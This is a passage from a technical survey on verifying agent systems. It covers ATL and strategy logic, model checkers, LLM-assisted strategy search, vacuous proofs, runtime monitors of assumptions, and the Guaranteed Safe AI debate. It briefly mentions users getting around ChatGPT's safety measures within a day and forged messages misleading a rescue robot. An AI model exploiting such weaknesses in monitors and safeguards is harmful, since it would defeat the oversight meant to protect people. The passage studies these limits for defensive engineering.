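In ATL, each agent is either a member of the group or a potential opponent, which doesn't suit agents that each have their own goal. Strategy logic, which Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman introduced, gives strategies names, so a formula can have the form "there is a strategy x for robot 1 such that, for every strategy y of robot 2, …". A formula can also require two robots to follow the same strategy, or express a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent that misses its goal could achieve it by changing only its own strategy. Strategy logic can express everything ATL can, but checking its formulas is much harder in general.

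Three tools cover most of these questions:

- MCMAS checks properties about time, knowledge and the abilities of groups. It is a symbolic checker, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio wrote in 2013 that such checkers could handle around 10¹⁵ states and more. An extension, MCMAS-SLK, checks strategy logic.
- PRISM-games handles games in which actions have random outcomes. It can determine, for example, whether two robots can ensure a delivery with probability at least 0.9 whatever a third robot does.
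- VITAMIN, which Ferrando and Malvone presented in 2025, is an open-source checker built from exchangeable modules. It supports ATL and several variants.

Galimullin and colleagues list electronic voting protocols, autonomous submarines and smart contracts among the systems that researchers have verified with ATL and its extension for knowledge. But the verification tools for these logics check a hand-written model, so anyone using them to establish what a group of BDI agents can do must also show that the model matches the agents' programs.

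### Getting help from language models

Two papers from June 2026 use large language models for parts of this work. Aruta, Malvone and colleagues use one to search for "natural" strategies, which are short ordered lists of rules such as "if the door is locked, unlock it; otherwise go in". Each rule has a condition and an action, so it resembles a BDI agent's plan. The total length of the conditions must not exceed a limit *k*. For memoryless natural strategies, model checking takes polynomial time if *k* is fixed, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with *k*.

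Their system gives the game and the goal to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, which proposes a strategy. VITAMIN then checks whether the strategy achieves the goal. If it doesn't, VITAMIN sends back a diagnosis, and the language model can try again. An accepted strategy is correct for the model of the game, even if the language model is unreliable.

On 1,411 test cases, the system proposed a strategy that failed the check in 41 and missed a possible strategy in 72, which gives an accuracy of 92%. Another 51 cases were excluded because the language model's output was unusable, mostly because it ran into a length limit. Counting these as failures would lower the accuracy to about 89%. The largest reported game, with 50 states and a group of 11 agents, took about 200 seconds, whereas an older tool that searches all strategies ran out of time at 14 states. However, an exhaustive search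 can also prove that no strategy exists, so the comparison favors the new system. When the language model finds no strategy, one may still exist, unless an ordinary ATL check has already ruled it out.

In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), Aruta, Improta and colleagues use language models to turn English requirements into ATL or its extension ATL\*. Two experts wrote 1,100 examples, and 218 of these formed the test set. The best small model trained on the examples translated 84% of the test set correctly, and GPT-5.4, which was shown only a few examples, translated 86% correctly. The difference is too small to be meaningful. Both scores are estimates, because another language model judged any answer that didn't match the experts' formula exactly.

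English often leaves open who has to cooperate with whom. For example, "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" may mean that each rover can keep itself safe, even if the other rovers try to push it in. Or it may mean that the rovers can all stay safe if they work together, which is a weaker requirement. The experts' answer contains a formula for each reading. VITAMIN's parser rejects formulas with faulty syntax, but it cannot detect that a well-formed formula has the wrong meaning. If about one translation in seven is wrong, somebody who can read the logic still has to check every translation before relying on the result.

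### Any number of agents

Designers of warehouses or robot swarms often don't know how many robots there will be, and no checker can check infinitely many group sizes individually. Kouvaros and Lomuscio explain that checking a property for every group size is undecidable in general, but that some classes of systems have a cutoff number of agents. If a property holds at the cutoff, it also holds for every larger number.

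In the class they study, all agents run the same program, and an action involves either one agent alone or all of them at once. The properties may not use the operator "at the next step", because it could be used to count the agents. Under these conditions, the cutoff is the number of different agents that the property mentions. Suppose a property mentions two robots. Deleting the private actions of all the others from any run of a larger group leaves a possible run of those two. Conversely, any run of two robots can occur in a larger group, with the additional robots copying the first one. So the two robots can do the same things in a group of any size.

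Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this to many robots on parallel tracks, which move forward in step until they stop. They proved that any robot that has stopped knows that every other robot is in the permitted region. It may not know that every other robot has stopped, because the sensors may show different values. Checking two robots is enough to establish this for any number, and their tool MCMAS-P did so in under 0.1 seconds. Ordinary MCMAS had not finished building the model for 90 robots after an hour.

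The restrictions exclude many real groups. For example, passing a box from one robot to another involves two robots, not just one or the whole group. For broader classes, *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes procedures that first look for a cutoff and stop without an answer if they can't find one. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and two colleagues later extended the approach to open systems, in which agents join and leave during a run, and built the tool MCMAS-OP for them. The general problem is undecidable for open systems too, so the tool works only for certain classes of them.

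### Honest messages and hostile agents

Even a proof for any number of agents usually assumes that each new agent runs a program from a known list, so it doesn't cover an intruder running some other program. The lifting robot, for example, adopts the content of any message from the searcher as a belief without testing it. A forged message could send it to an empty square, where the simpler version of its program would move some rubble and conclude that the human is free. This belief doesn't record where the human was, so the robot might then ignore the searcher's genuine message because it already regards its goal as achieved. Both properties that Dennis and colleagues proved would still be true, and so would their conclusion about the pair.

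They assume that the lifter eventually receives whatever the searcher sends by radio. This assumption guarantees neither of the two things honesty requires: that the lifter receives only what the searcher has sent, and that what the searcher sends is true.

To allow for hostile senders, verifiers can let any message arrive at any time, as they do with percepts. A safety property that passes this check holds no matter who sends the messages, as long as the list of possible messages is complete. For example, verifiers could prove that a lifter lifts a beam only if its own sensors have detected a human. Liveness properties will mostly fail, since an enemy can block the radio or keep sending the lifter to the wrong place. To prove that the rescue eventually succeeds, the designers have to assume some limit on what the enemy can do.

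ATL accounts for hostile agents, because a group can ensure something only if it succeeds against everything the others might do within the actions that the model gives them. The security requirement "the attacker has no strategy for reaching a bad state" can be far too weak, because a strategy counts only if it is certain to succeed. A thief with one attempt at the three-code safe has no such strategy, but will still open it in one case out of three. A check in basic ATL would at least report the danger, because it treats the thief as knowing the code. A stricter requirement is that no run leads to an open safe. If that is impossible, the designers can set a limit on the thief's chance of success and check it with a tool such as PRISM-games.

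## What does a passed check guarantee?

When a model checker finds no violation, it reports little more than that the property holds. That result depends on conditions spread across the program, the property, the environment model and the tool itself, and someone has to collect them before the result can be interpreted.

### One result written out in full

In one of their satellite checks, Dennis and colleagues allowed a single thruster, x, to break. The checker confirmed a formula of the form

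(a₁ ∧ a₂ ∧ a₃ ∧ a₄) ⇒ ◇B maintaining(middle)

The conclusion is that the satellite eventually believes it is holding the middle position in a line. The four assumptions are:

1. Whenever the agent asks for a plan to reach the middle position, it eventually believes it has one.
2. Whenever it executes that plan, it eventually believes it is in position.
3. Whenever it switches thruster x to another fuel line, it eventually stops believing that x is broken.
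4. Once it believes x is broken, it never believes it has aborted because of a thruster failure.

The formula doesn't contain the remaining conditions:

| Condition | In this check |
|---|---|
| Program | The satellite's plans, including those added after earlier checks had failed |
| Language | Gwendolen, as AJPF's interpreter executes it |
| Agents | One satellite, with no messages from others |
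| Percepts | Any combination of four: the satellite is close to the middle position, x is broken, x is using its first fuel line, a plan for the middle position is available |
| Timing | Percepts change only when the agent acts |

A passed check therefore guarantees that in every run of this program, executed by these rules and with these inputs at these times, if all four assumptions hold, the satellite at some moment believes it is holding the middle position. If anyone changes a row of the table, the guarantee doesn't apply until someone repeats the check or shows that the change makes no difference.

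"At some moment" sets no deadline, and the formula remains true even if the satellite drops the belief one cycle later. To conclude that the satellite is actually in the middle, Dennis and colleagues also need an analysis of the sensors to show that it is there whenever it believes it is.

Weaker assumptions usually lead to a weaker conclusion. When Fisher and colleagues allowed faults that their satellite cannot repair, they could prove only that the satellite either eventually believes, from then on, that it is on its path, or tells ground control about a problem. This result may be more useful because it still holds when something goes badly wrong.

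### Passes that establish nothing

The four assumptions are about the agent's beliefs, so whether they hold depends partly on the program under test. The satellite's sensors can report "close to the middle", but the program must turn this into the belief "in position". Suppose a programmer accidentally deletes that code. The satellite then asks for a plan, receives it and executes it, but never believes it is in position. Every such run breaks the second assumption, and a run that breaks an assumption cannot be a counterexample, so the damaged program passes the check.

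A check can pass vacuously. In logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false, so a property whose condition never holds in a program is true of that program, whatever else the program does. Contradictory assumptions have the same effect, and so can a misspelled name. A property that applies only when the agent performs the action `handover` will pass if the program calls that action `hand_over`.

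A simple precaution is to run a second check that the condition *never* holds, which for the satellite is the formula ¬(a₁ ∧ a₂ ∧ a₃ ∧ a₄). This check should fail and return a counterexample, a run in which all four assumptions are true. If it passes, the assumptions never all hold together, and the original result guarantees nothing. The counterexample is also worth inspecting, because if the thruster never breaks in that run, it doesn't show that the repair plans were ever used. Verifiers can also introduce a fault into the program, for instance by removing a guard, and see whether the original check then fails.

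Better still, they can write the assumptions about inputs instead of beliefs. If the second assumption required only that the *percept* "close to the middle" eventually arrives, the damaged program would fail the check, as it should.

### How harm can follow from a true result

Imagine a robot that takes medicines to hospital patients. A checker has confirmed, and not vacuously, that whenever the robot hands over a medicine, it believes it is facing the right patient:

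□(A hand_over → B right_patient)

Patients can still come to harm:

- The robot gives the right patient the same medicine twice. The property doesn't mention doses.
- A nurse has mixed up two wristbands, so the robot's belief is false.
- Two patients stand close together and the scanner reports both names at once. The environment model supplied only one name at a time, so the checker never explored what the robot does next.
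- The robot orders its drawer to lock, but the lock jams, and a visiting child takes tablets from the open drawer.
- The hospital runs the program on a faster interpreter that chooses plans in a different order. Or a bug made the checker skip some states, or a memory fault changes one patient's number into another's.
- The check covered a ward with three patients. On a ward with thirty, the robot's delivery list overflows and new entries overwrite old ones.

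More checking would help with some of these. A second property could cover doses, and a larger environment model could include double scans. No amount of checking the robot's program will prevent the mixed-up wristbands or the jammed lock.

The first case may matter most. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, writes in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, most of the danger comes from the requirements people ask the checker to prove.

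The last case is easy to overlook because the notation can hide it. AJPF's property language has no "every", so when Dennis and colleagues write that their search robot will visit "every square in the grid", the phrase abbreviates a list of the nine squares in a 3-by-3 grid. The proof doesn't cover larger grids. Generalising requires a separate argument, such as the cutoff theorem that Kouvaros and Lomuscio proved for certain groups of identical agents.

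### Over-approximation and liveness

A model with arbitrary percepts includes every run that can really occur, along with others that can't. Any safety or liveness property that passes the check therefore holds in the real runs too. But liveness properties often fail only because of runs that can't occur.

When a safety property fails in the extra runs, a designer can usually fix this by adding a guard that makes the agent wait until it has the information it needs. A liveness property requires the agent to eventually reach a goal, but in some of the extra runs the percept it is waiting for never arrives, so no program can satisfy the property in those runs.

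Merging states can also cause a false failure. Suppose a robot has to pass through three doors, and the model records only whether any doors are left. Because the model doesn't count the doors, the state "doors left" can lead to "no doors left" or back to itself. The model thus contains a run in which the robot passes through doors forever. The real robot finishes after three, so the property "eventually no doors are left" fails in the model even though it holds for the robot.

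Assumptions such as the satellite's remove the unwanted runs, but the model is then an over-approximation only if the assumptions are true.

A safety result also has the advantage that it still holds if a run is cut short. If the power fails halfway through, the robot has committed no violation up to that point, but it may not have done what it was guaranteed to do eventually.

### Turning assumptions into a probability

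Suppose that each of the satellite's four assumptions fails with a probability of at most 1% per mission. The conclusion can fail only if at least one assumption does, so

P(conclusion fails) ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.04

and the conclusion holds with a probability of at least 96%. The assumptions don't have to be independent of one another. If two of them fail together, the sum counts that mission twice, which only makes the estimate more cautious. When each fails in exactly 1% of missions, the chance that at least one fails is 4% if they never fail together, 3.94% if they are independent, and 1% if a single cause such as a power cut always brings down all four.

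Adding a fifth assumption, this one about the sensors and also with a 1% chance of failure, lowers the guarantee to 95% but extends it from what the satellite believes to where the satellite is. With a hundred such assumptions, the chances of failure add up to 100%, so the rule no longer guarantees anything.

Dennis and colleagues hope for a theorem in which 98% reliability of both sensors and actions leads to a 97% guarantee about the agent's beliefs. If these figures are probabilities for a single mission, adding the two 2% chances of failure gives a guarantee of only 96%. To reach 97%, the proof would have to use something about the program, perhaps that it recovers from some errors.

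It matters whether a percentage applies to a whole mission or to a single step. A robot that reads its sensor 100 times per mission can have an error probability of only 0.01% per reading if the total is to stay within 1%. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) considers a model of the world that is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, and concludes that a property proved in the model holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, that is about 37%. This bound requires ε to limit the error probability at each step *given* that the model has been right so far. Without that condition, the error probabilities of the steps have to be added, and 1,000 times 0.1% is 100%, so there is no guarantee.

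The 1% could come from trials, but not from the model check itself. If an assumption holds in 299 missions out of 299, we can be 95% confident that it fails in at most 1% of missions, provided that the missions were independent and that future ones will resemble them. If four assumptions are each tested this way in separate trials, our confidence that all four 1% limits are right may be as low as 80%.

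Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They infer that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The evidence is weaker than "probably" suggests, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of completing the distance without a failure. For 95% confidence, the car would have to drive about three million miles without a failure. They add that the estimate might no longer apply if human drivers became more aggressive around such cars.

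Engineers can also calculate a figure from the parts of a system. If each of two sensors misses one obstacle in ten, and the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in a hundred. But if fog blinds them both, the figure could be as high as one in ten. So the final addition doesn't require independence, but calculating the numbers that go into it may. It is also hard to see what trials would provide a percentage for "the checker has no relevant bug".

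### Can anyone prove something about the physical world?

In 1960, an American early-warning system mistook the rising moon for a massive missile attack. Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, asked what would have followed if the system had been proven correct. Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, recalls that Smith used the incident to question the value of correctness proofs.

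He argues that a program and its specification both describe the world through a model, and every model leaves things out. A proof compares the program with the specification, but the machine acts in the world, including the parts the model omits. So the proof cannot show that the model is good enough. If the designers of a warning system never thought of the moon, they might specify that any large radar echo from beyond the horizon counts as an attack. A program that raised the alarm at moonrise would then be correct by that specification.

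In 1988 another philosopher, James Fetzer, criticized program verification on different grounds. He argued that a proof establishes only what follows from its premises, while we can learn only from experience what a physical computer will do when it executes an instruction. He concluded that we can prove things about an algorithm as a mathematical object but never about a program running on a machine. Researchers in the field protested that they had never promised an absolute guarantee about running programs.

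Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that the argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. He adds that E = mc² is also a mathematical theorem, and has had dramatic effects in the real world. This example supports Fetzer's argument as much as it undermines it, since physicists trust the equation because experiments have confirmed it, not only because it follows from other equations. Fetzer's point is a reason to list "the computer executes the language correctly" among the assumptions and to test it, but not a reason to give up proofs.

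*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, accepts that proofs depend on models and proposes to make the model explicit. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one with three components: a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The verifier may produce a proof or a limit on the probability of failure. The world model has to cover all effects relevant to the specification and should, where feasible, over-approximate them.

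They argue that tests alone cannot provide enough confidence, especially when someone is trying to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safety measures within a day. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

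To the objection that the world is too complex to model, Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies:

- A model can include its own uncertainty. For example, it can allow each person a whole set of possible behaviours, and the verifier then has to check all of them.
- An AI system that could carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would itself need an accurate picture of the world, so accurate models must be possible.
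- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts them where people can see them.

The second reply is the weakest. A system only needs to predict the results of one working plan to do harm, but a proof of safety has to cover every plan the system might choose, in a model that people can audit.

Dickson answered in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also from 2024, that no engineered system in the physical world has the kind of guarantee they want. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in its onboard software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software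 would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

Dickson thinks the threats that matter most are far harder to model than a landing. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require simulating its effects over several years on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. We also lack the measurements needed to start such a simulation. A multi-year project at Google mapped only a millionth of a human brain. He doesn't expect AI to remove these obstacles until it is superintelligent, which would be too late. Finally, a customer who receives a machine with a proof cannot easily tell whether the proof describes that machine. Checked agents raise the same problem, because someone has to confirm that the agent being run is the version that passed.

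A reader of Dickson's essay objected that he had made the task harder than it is. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, and a machine could do this by comparing each order with a list, without simulating anybody. This seems right, but such a machine might still produce a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. Martinez Suñe objected to Dickson's claim that the proposal needs a failure rate of zero, arguing that it needs a quantified rate.

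The fullest defence, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), mainly argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, "The temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true and useful even if nobody can predict the temperature itself. The paper also cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The developers modelled the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most human players. This is evidence that simple models can predict well, but it isn't enough for a proof, because nobody has certified how far the springs may differ from the rubber.

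One reader of the defence called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build over-approximations of this kind that are tight enough to prove something, and another asked how one would over-approximate human psychology. Pedestrians on a road illustrate the difficulty. A model in which they can do anything, including appear right in front of a car, certainly covers reality, but no moving car is safe in it. If we assume that pedestrians never run faster than 10 metres per second and never step out from behind parked vans, a proof becomes possible, but it no longer applies once a child steps out from behind a van. It is much harder to think of a true and useful limit on what people might do after a long conversation with a persuasive machine.

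Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, takes a position between the camps. He likes formal verification and wants it in a broad portfolio, but thinks many papers claim too much for it. Both camps accept that every guarantee rests on assumptions. They disagree about whether any assumptions are weak enough to be true and strong enough to yield a useful conclusion. Such assumptions exist for braking distances and altitudes, but the defenders have so far offered only a research programme for the effects of AI systems on people and societies.

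### What the agent check gives up

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The highest rank has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Checking an agent against arbitrary percepts comes close to this, since the result doesn't depend on what the world is like. But checking a few hundred lines of Gwendolen probably doesn't provide the safety that the rest of the field is still hoping to achieve.

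Dalrymple and colleagues note that without a world model, one can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what those outputs cause. For example, the property "the robot never moves unless it believes the lane is clear" relates the robot's actions to its own data, but "the robot never collides with a forklift" is about an outcome, so verifying it requires a world model.

They also consider requiring that an AI system never give advice it believes to be harmful, which is much like Fisher and colleagues' requirement. They object that nobody can reliably extract beliefs from a black box. A BDI agent stores its beliefs in readable form, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

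For the warehouse robot, a small model of the environment can support a stronger claim than "it never knowingly chooses danger", which Fisher and colleagues hold is as much as anyone can reasonably claim about an agent without a complete model. Suppose the robot reaches the far side of the lane at most 4 seconds after the sensor reading, and forklifts never exceed 3 metres per second. A forklift can then travel at most 12 metres in that time. If the robot believes the lane is clear only when there is no forklift within 12 metres, the two cannot collide. This model has three premises, and people can check each of them with a stopwatch, a speed limiter or a tape measure. But somebody has to supply the model, because the check of the robot's reasoning would pass even if the sensor could detect forklifts only within 2 metres.

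## Can the assumptions be watched while the system runs?

An inspector can check some assumptions before a robotic forklift starts work, such as that its speed limiter works. Others, such as that a driver never presses both pedals at once, can fail on any day of operation. *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) proposes using a single description of such assumptions for both model checking and runtime monitoring. A translator generates the model checker's percepts from the description, leaving out every combination that the assumptions exclude. While the system runs, a monitor compares events with the same description and reports the first one that doesn't fit.

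Assumptions reduce the number of cases a check has to cover, and some checks are impossible without them. But suppose a cruise control fails when the driver presses both pedals. A check that assumes drivers never do this will pass, and the car can still crash. A monitor can detect when the assumption is broken and the proof no longer applies, though it can't make the assumption true.

### One description, two uses

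The description is a trace expression, a formula for a set of event sequences. Here, an event is the arrival of a percept (+), its disappearance (−), or an action by the agent. The expression *e* : τ describes the sequences that begin with the event *e* and continue as τ describes, and τ₁ ∨ τ₂ allows either alternative. Leaving out repeated reports that change nothing, three equations are enough to express that the driver presses the accelerator only when it is safe:

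*Neither* = +safe : *Safe*

*Safe* = (+pedal : *Both*) ∨ (−safe : *Neither*)

*Both* = −pedal : *Safe*

Each name records which of the two percepts are present. The sequence +safe, +pedal, −pedal, −safe fits the description, starting and ending at *Neither*. But if the car in front brakes while the driver is accelerating, the percept "safe" disappears with the pedal still down. *Both* has no branch for that event, so this run breaks the assumption even though the driver may have done nothing wrong.

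Other operators combine these expressions. A shuffle, τ₁ | τ₂, mixes the events of two expressions in any order, and an intersection, τ₁ ∧ τ₂, allows only sequences that satisfy both. The full description starts with a shuffle of all percepts and actions, which allows every sequence, and intersects it with one expression for each assumption. Trace expressions can also describe properties that LTL can't, such as a rover leaving exactly as many soil samples at its base as it has collected, though the case studies don't need this.

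For the model checker, the translator turns the description into Java code that supplies percepts to the agent. "Safe" and "pedal" have four possible combinations, but the code supplies only three, because "pedal" without "safe" matches none of the equations. For the monitor, a Prolog program stores the current expression. When an event arrives, the program replaces that expression with one that may follow it. If +pedal arrives in *Neither*, no expression may follow, so the program reports a violation.

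Non-specialists found trace expressions hard to write, so *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) added a simpler language on top of them. In this language, the example becomes one line, "when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe". Other constraints require one event to come before another, or an action to cause a percept.

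A silent monitor means that the proof applies only if the checker explored every run the monitor accepts. Ferrando and colleagues leave proving this to future work, and the translation they describe doesn't quite achieve it. If one percept has to come before another, the Java code supplies the second only after the first has appeared in an earlier set. But the monitor also accepts a run in which both arrive in the right order between two of the agent's cycles, so that the agent receives them together. The monitor also accepts changes in percepts at any time, whereas during the check they change only when the agent acts or sleeps.

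### A cruise control and a Mars rover

Ferrando and colleagues tried the method on a version of the cruise control agent from the earlier studies and on a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover. They checked the cruise control under one set of assumptions in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) and under another in the 2021 paper.

| System | Assumptions | Check without them | Check with them |
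|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 2018 | The driver accelerates only when it is safe, and never presses both pedals | 4,906 states, 30 min 37 s | 1,677 states, 8 min 22 s |
| Cruise control, 2021 | The driver accelerates only when it is safe, and has accelerated before the car reaches the speed limit | 7,378 states, 12 min 7 s | 2,947 states, 4 min 33 s |
| Curiosity rover, 2021 | Nine constraints on its mast, arm and wheels | Ran out of memory | 10,438 states, 51 s |

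The property for the cruise control was that once the car has believed that it is safe, it will always eventually believe that it is safe or that it is braking. In 2021, the assumptions reduced the number of states to 40% of what it was without them. The rule about safe acceleration leaves 12 of the 16 combinations of percepts. Until the driver first accelerates, the rule about the speed limit leaves only 6.

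The rule about the speed limit is strange for a cruise control, which can accelerate by itself. If the agent brings the car up to the limit before the driver has touched the pedal, the percept "at speed limit" violates the assumption. The check therefore left out a case that cruise control is meant to handle. The constraint language could have expressed the intended rule, that the *agent* accelerates before the car reaches the limit. Running the monitor on an ordinary drive would expose the mistake, which is a good reason to use monitors during testing.

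To see what happens when an assumption fails, Ferrando and colleagues changed the agent so that it no longer overrides the driver. The property then fails under arbitrary percepts, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation prevents the car from ever braking. It holds under the assumption that the driver never accelerates when it is unsafe. In a motorway simulation, they could make the car crash by accelerating in unsafe conditions, and the monitor logged a violation at the moment they accelerated.

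The rover patrols four waypoints, raising and lowering its mast and moving its arm on the way. It has eight percepts, which gives 256 possible combinations of percepts at each step. The constraints require all its parts to be ready before it can complete a movement, and rule out reports that the mast or arm is both open and closed. Another assumption is that every command to open or close the mast or arm works. Under these assumptions, the checker confirmed that whenever the rover believes it is patrolling the first waypoint with its mast open and its arm closed, it eventually believes it is patrolling the second with its mast closed and its arm open.

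Ferrando and colleagues then made the simulated mast fail to open. The expected percept never arrived, but the monitor reported the failure only when the rover issued its next command, to turn its wheels. The constraint sets no time limit, so if the rover had waited for the mast before doing anything else, the monitor would have raised no alarm during the wait. A slow mast can also trigger the same alarm as a jammed one.

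The monitor took about 0.5 milliseconds per event for the cruise control and 0.68 for the rover. These times didn't grow over runs of up to 500 events, because the stored expression never gets longer. Memory use hardly changed either. The measurements come from a computer with an Intel i7 processor, not from a rover's onboard computer.

### What a monitor can conclude

A monitor has only ever seen a finite beginning of a run. For some formulas, no beginning settles the matter, so Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart defined a version of LTL with a third truth value, "inconclusive". The possible verdicts depend on the form of the assumption:

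| Assumption | Can a finite run break it? | Can a finite run fulfil it for good? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver never accelerates when it is unsafe | Yes | No |
| A plan arrives at some time | No | Yes |
| Every request for a plan eventually gets one | No | No |
| Every request for a plan gets one within ten seconds | Yes | No |

For the satellite whose guarantee depends on four assumptions, a monitor can detect the failure of only one, which is that a broken thruster never leads the satellite to believe it has aborted. The other three require something to happen eventually after a request or an action, so no monitor can ever report that they have failed.

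Adding a deadline, such as ten seconds, solves this problem. If every plan arrives within ten seconds, the proof's weaker assumption that every plan eventually arrives also holds. But a plan that arrives after eleven seconds sets off an alarm, even though it satisfies that assumption.

Even an immediate alarm may come too late. A car at 30 metres per second travels 1.5 centimetres while the monitor processes an event, but it needs 56 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s². In the simulated crash, the situation was already unsafe when the driver broke the assumption. To gain time, designers can set the alarm to go off at a larger distance than the proof requires, but this causes more false alarms.

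A monitor also can't detect errors in its own input. The cruise control's monitor receives the percept "safe", not the measured distance it is based on, so a faulty sensor that always reports "safe" triggers no alarm, even when the car hits the one in front. Detecting the fault requires a second sensor or access to the raw measurements.

*Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*, a drone study by Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues, shows what monitors can do with such measurements. The flight plans it generates guarantee that the mission succeeds if the assumptions hold. If an assumption fails, the guarantee is still technically true, but the user may wrongly believe the mission has succeeded. The paper calls this a "silent mission failure".

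In Gorostiaga and colleagues' search-and-rescue mission, the plan assumes that the drone's photographs cover each zone completely. The monitor therefore checks whether the drone stays close to its target point, with roll and pitch below three degrees, throughout each exposure. It first smooths the noisy position readings. After the flight, operators can use the log to find photographs that may have missed part of a zone. The researchers also describe using the monitor during flight, where a violation makes the drone replan or abort the mission.

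### When some events are missing

The discussion so far has assumed that the monitor receives every event. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2026) extends the method to runs with gaps, where an event happened but the monitor has no record of which one. A probabilistic trace expression is an ordinary trace expression with a probability for each possible next event.

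In one example, ground control sends a Mars rover one message every 30 minutes. While the rover acts autonomously, the message is a ping with probability 0.9. Otherwise it is an order to drive at maximum speed (0.05), to stop (0.03) or to drive slowly (0.02). If an expected message doesn't arrive, the monitor keeps four candidate states, one for each possible message, weighted by these probabilities.

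Suppose the next message is a ping. The protocol allows pings only in autonomous mode, so one candidate remains. Its weight stays at 0.9 rather than rising to 1, because ground control may have sent an order to stop and then, against the protocol, a ping. Calculating the probability that ground control kept to the protocol would require knowing how often it makes mistakes, which the model doesn't include. If the next message is instead "keep", which the protocol allows only after an order, the other three candidates remain, with a total weight of 0.1.

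Ancona and colleagues define a second calculation, which also multiplies in the probabilities of the messages that arrived. A lost ping followed by a received one then gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This is the probability that the protocol produces that sequence of messages, whereas the first calculation uses only the probabilities of the guesses about the gap.

In this protocol, two gaps in a row lead to 16 candidates and three lead to 64. Ancona and colleagues suggest that several rovers could discard some candidates by comparing the messages they received. They have implemented the approach only as a proof of concept.

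Each gap in the record must also correspond to exactly one missing event. This is possible when events are reported on a timetable, but an obstacle sensor reports only when there is an obstacle, so if it misses one, it leaves no gap.

### After an alarm

Agents can act on an alarm only if they receive it in a form they can use. *RV4JaCa* (Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor for JaCaMo, a platform for programming groups of BDI agents. The monitor collects every message between the agents, and a separate program compares the messages with a protocol. The tool adds any violation to the beliefs of a special monitor agent, which can then warn the others. It monitors only messages, and the paper leaves checks of the agents' mental states to future work.

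One test of runtime monitoring used an assistant that helps hospital staff allocate beds through a chatbot. One rule requires the user to accept a proposed allocation, reject it or request a better one before changing the subject, once the assistant has validated it. Another rule requires the message after any question to be its answer. As written, this rule would also raise an alarm whenever two pairs of agents talk at the same time, which is normal in a group.

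If an alarm occurs during testing, Ferrando and colleagues recommend that developers revise the assumption, repeat the model check and test again. Once the system is in service, they suggest handing control to a human or a failsafe system, or reasoning again about whether the system is still safe. They don't implement or check any of these options.

An alarm means only that the proof doesn't apply to the agent's current run, not that there is danger. Pressing both pedals, for example, breaks an assumption but may do no harm. Ferrando and colleagues leave open how to tell harmless violations from dangerous ones, and a car that made an emergency stop at every alarm could cause accidents. Designers also have to decide how monitoring should resume, since a trace expression has no continuation after an event that it excludes.

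The fallback needs its own check, which can't rely on the assumption that has just failed. If the warehouse robot's fallback is to stop and call for help, for example, it is unsafe when the alarm goes off in the middle of the forklift lane. So the check has to start from every state in which an alarm can occur.

Since a BDI agent can receive the alarm as a belief, designers could write the fallback as ordinary plans and check it with the rest of the program. The environment model would respect the assumptions but could supply the percept "assumption broken" at any step. After that, it would supply every combination of percepts. This brings back the branches the assumptions had removed, and for the rover there were too many to fit in memory. A fallback should therefore depend on very few percepts, as the *Safe-ROS* agent does, whose only duty is to stop the robot near an obstacle. If a human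 takes over instead, the designers need evidence that this person can understand the situation and respond in time.

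## Can the reasoning of a language-model agent be model checked?

A model checker can work on a BDI agent because every line of the agent's program has a defined meaning. The plan `+collision : {B airborne} ← evade` determines when the aircraft evades, and the checker can look up the belief "airborne" in the agent's data. An LLM agent, in which a large language model chooses the actions or tool calls, has no such plan or belief entry. The model uses its weights, billions of numbers set by training, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. The agent's action results from a long series of these tokens.

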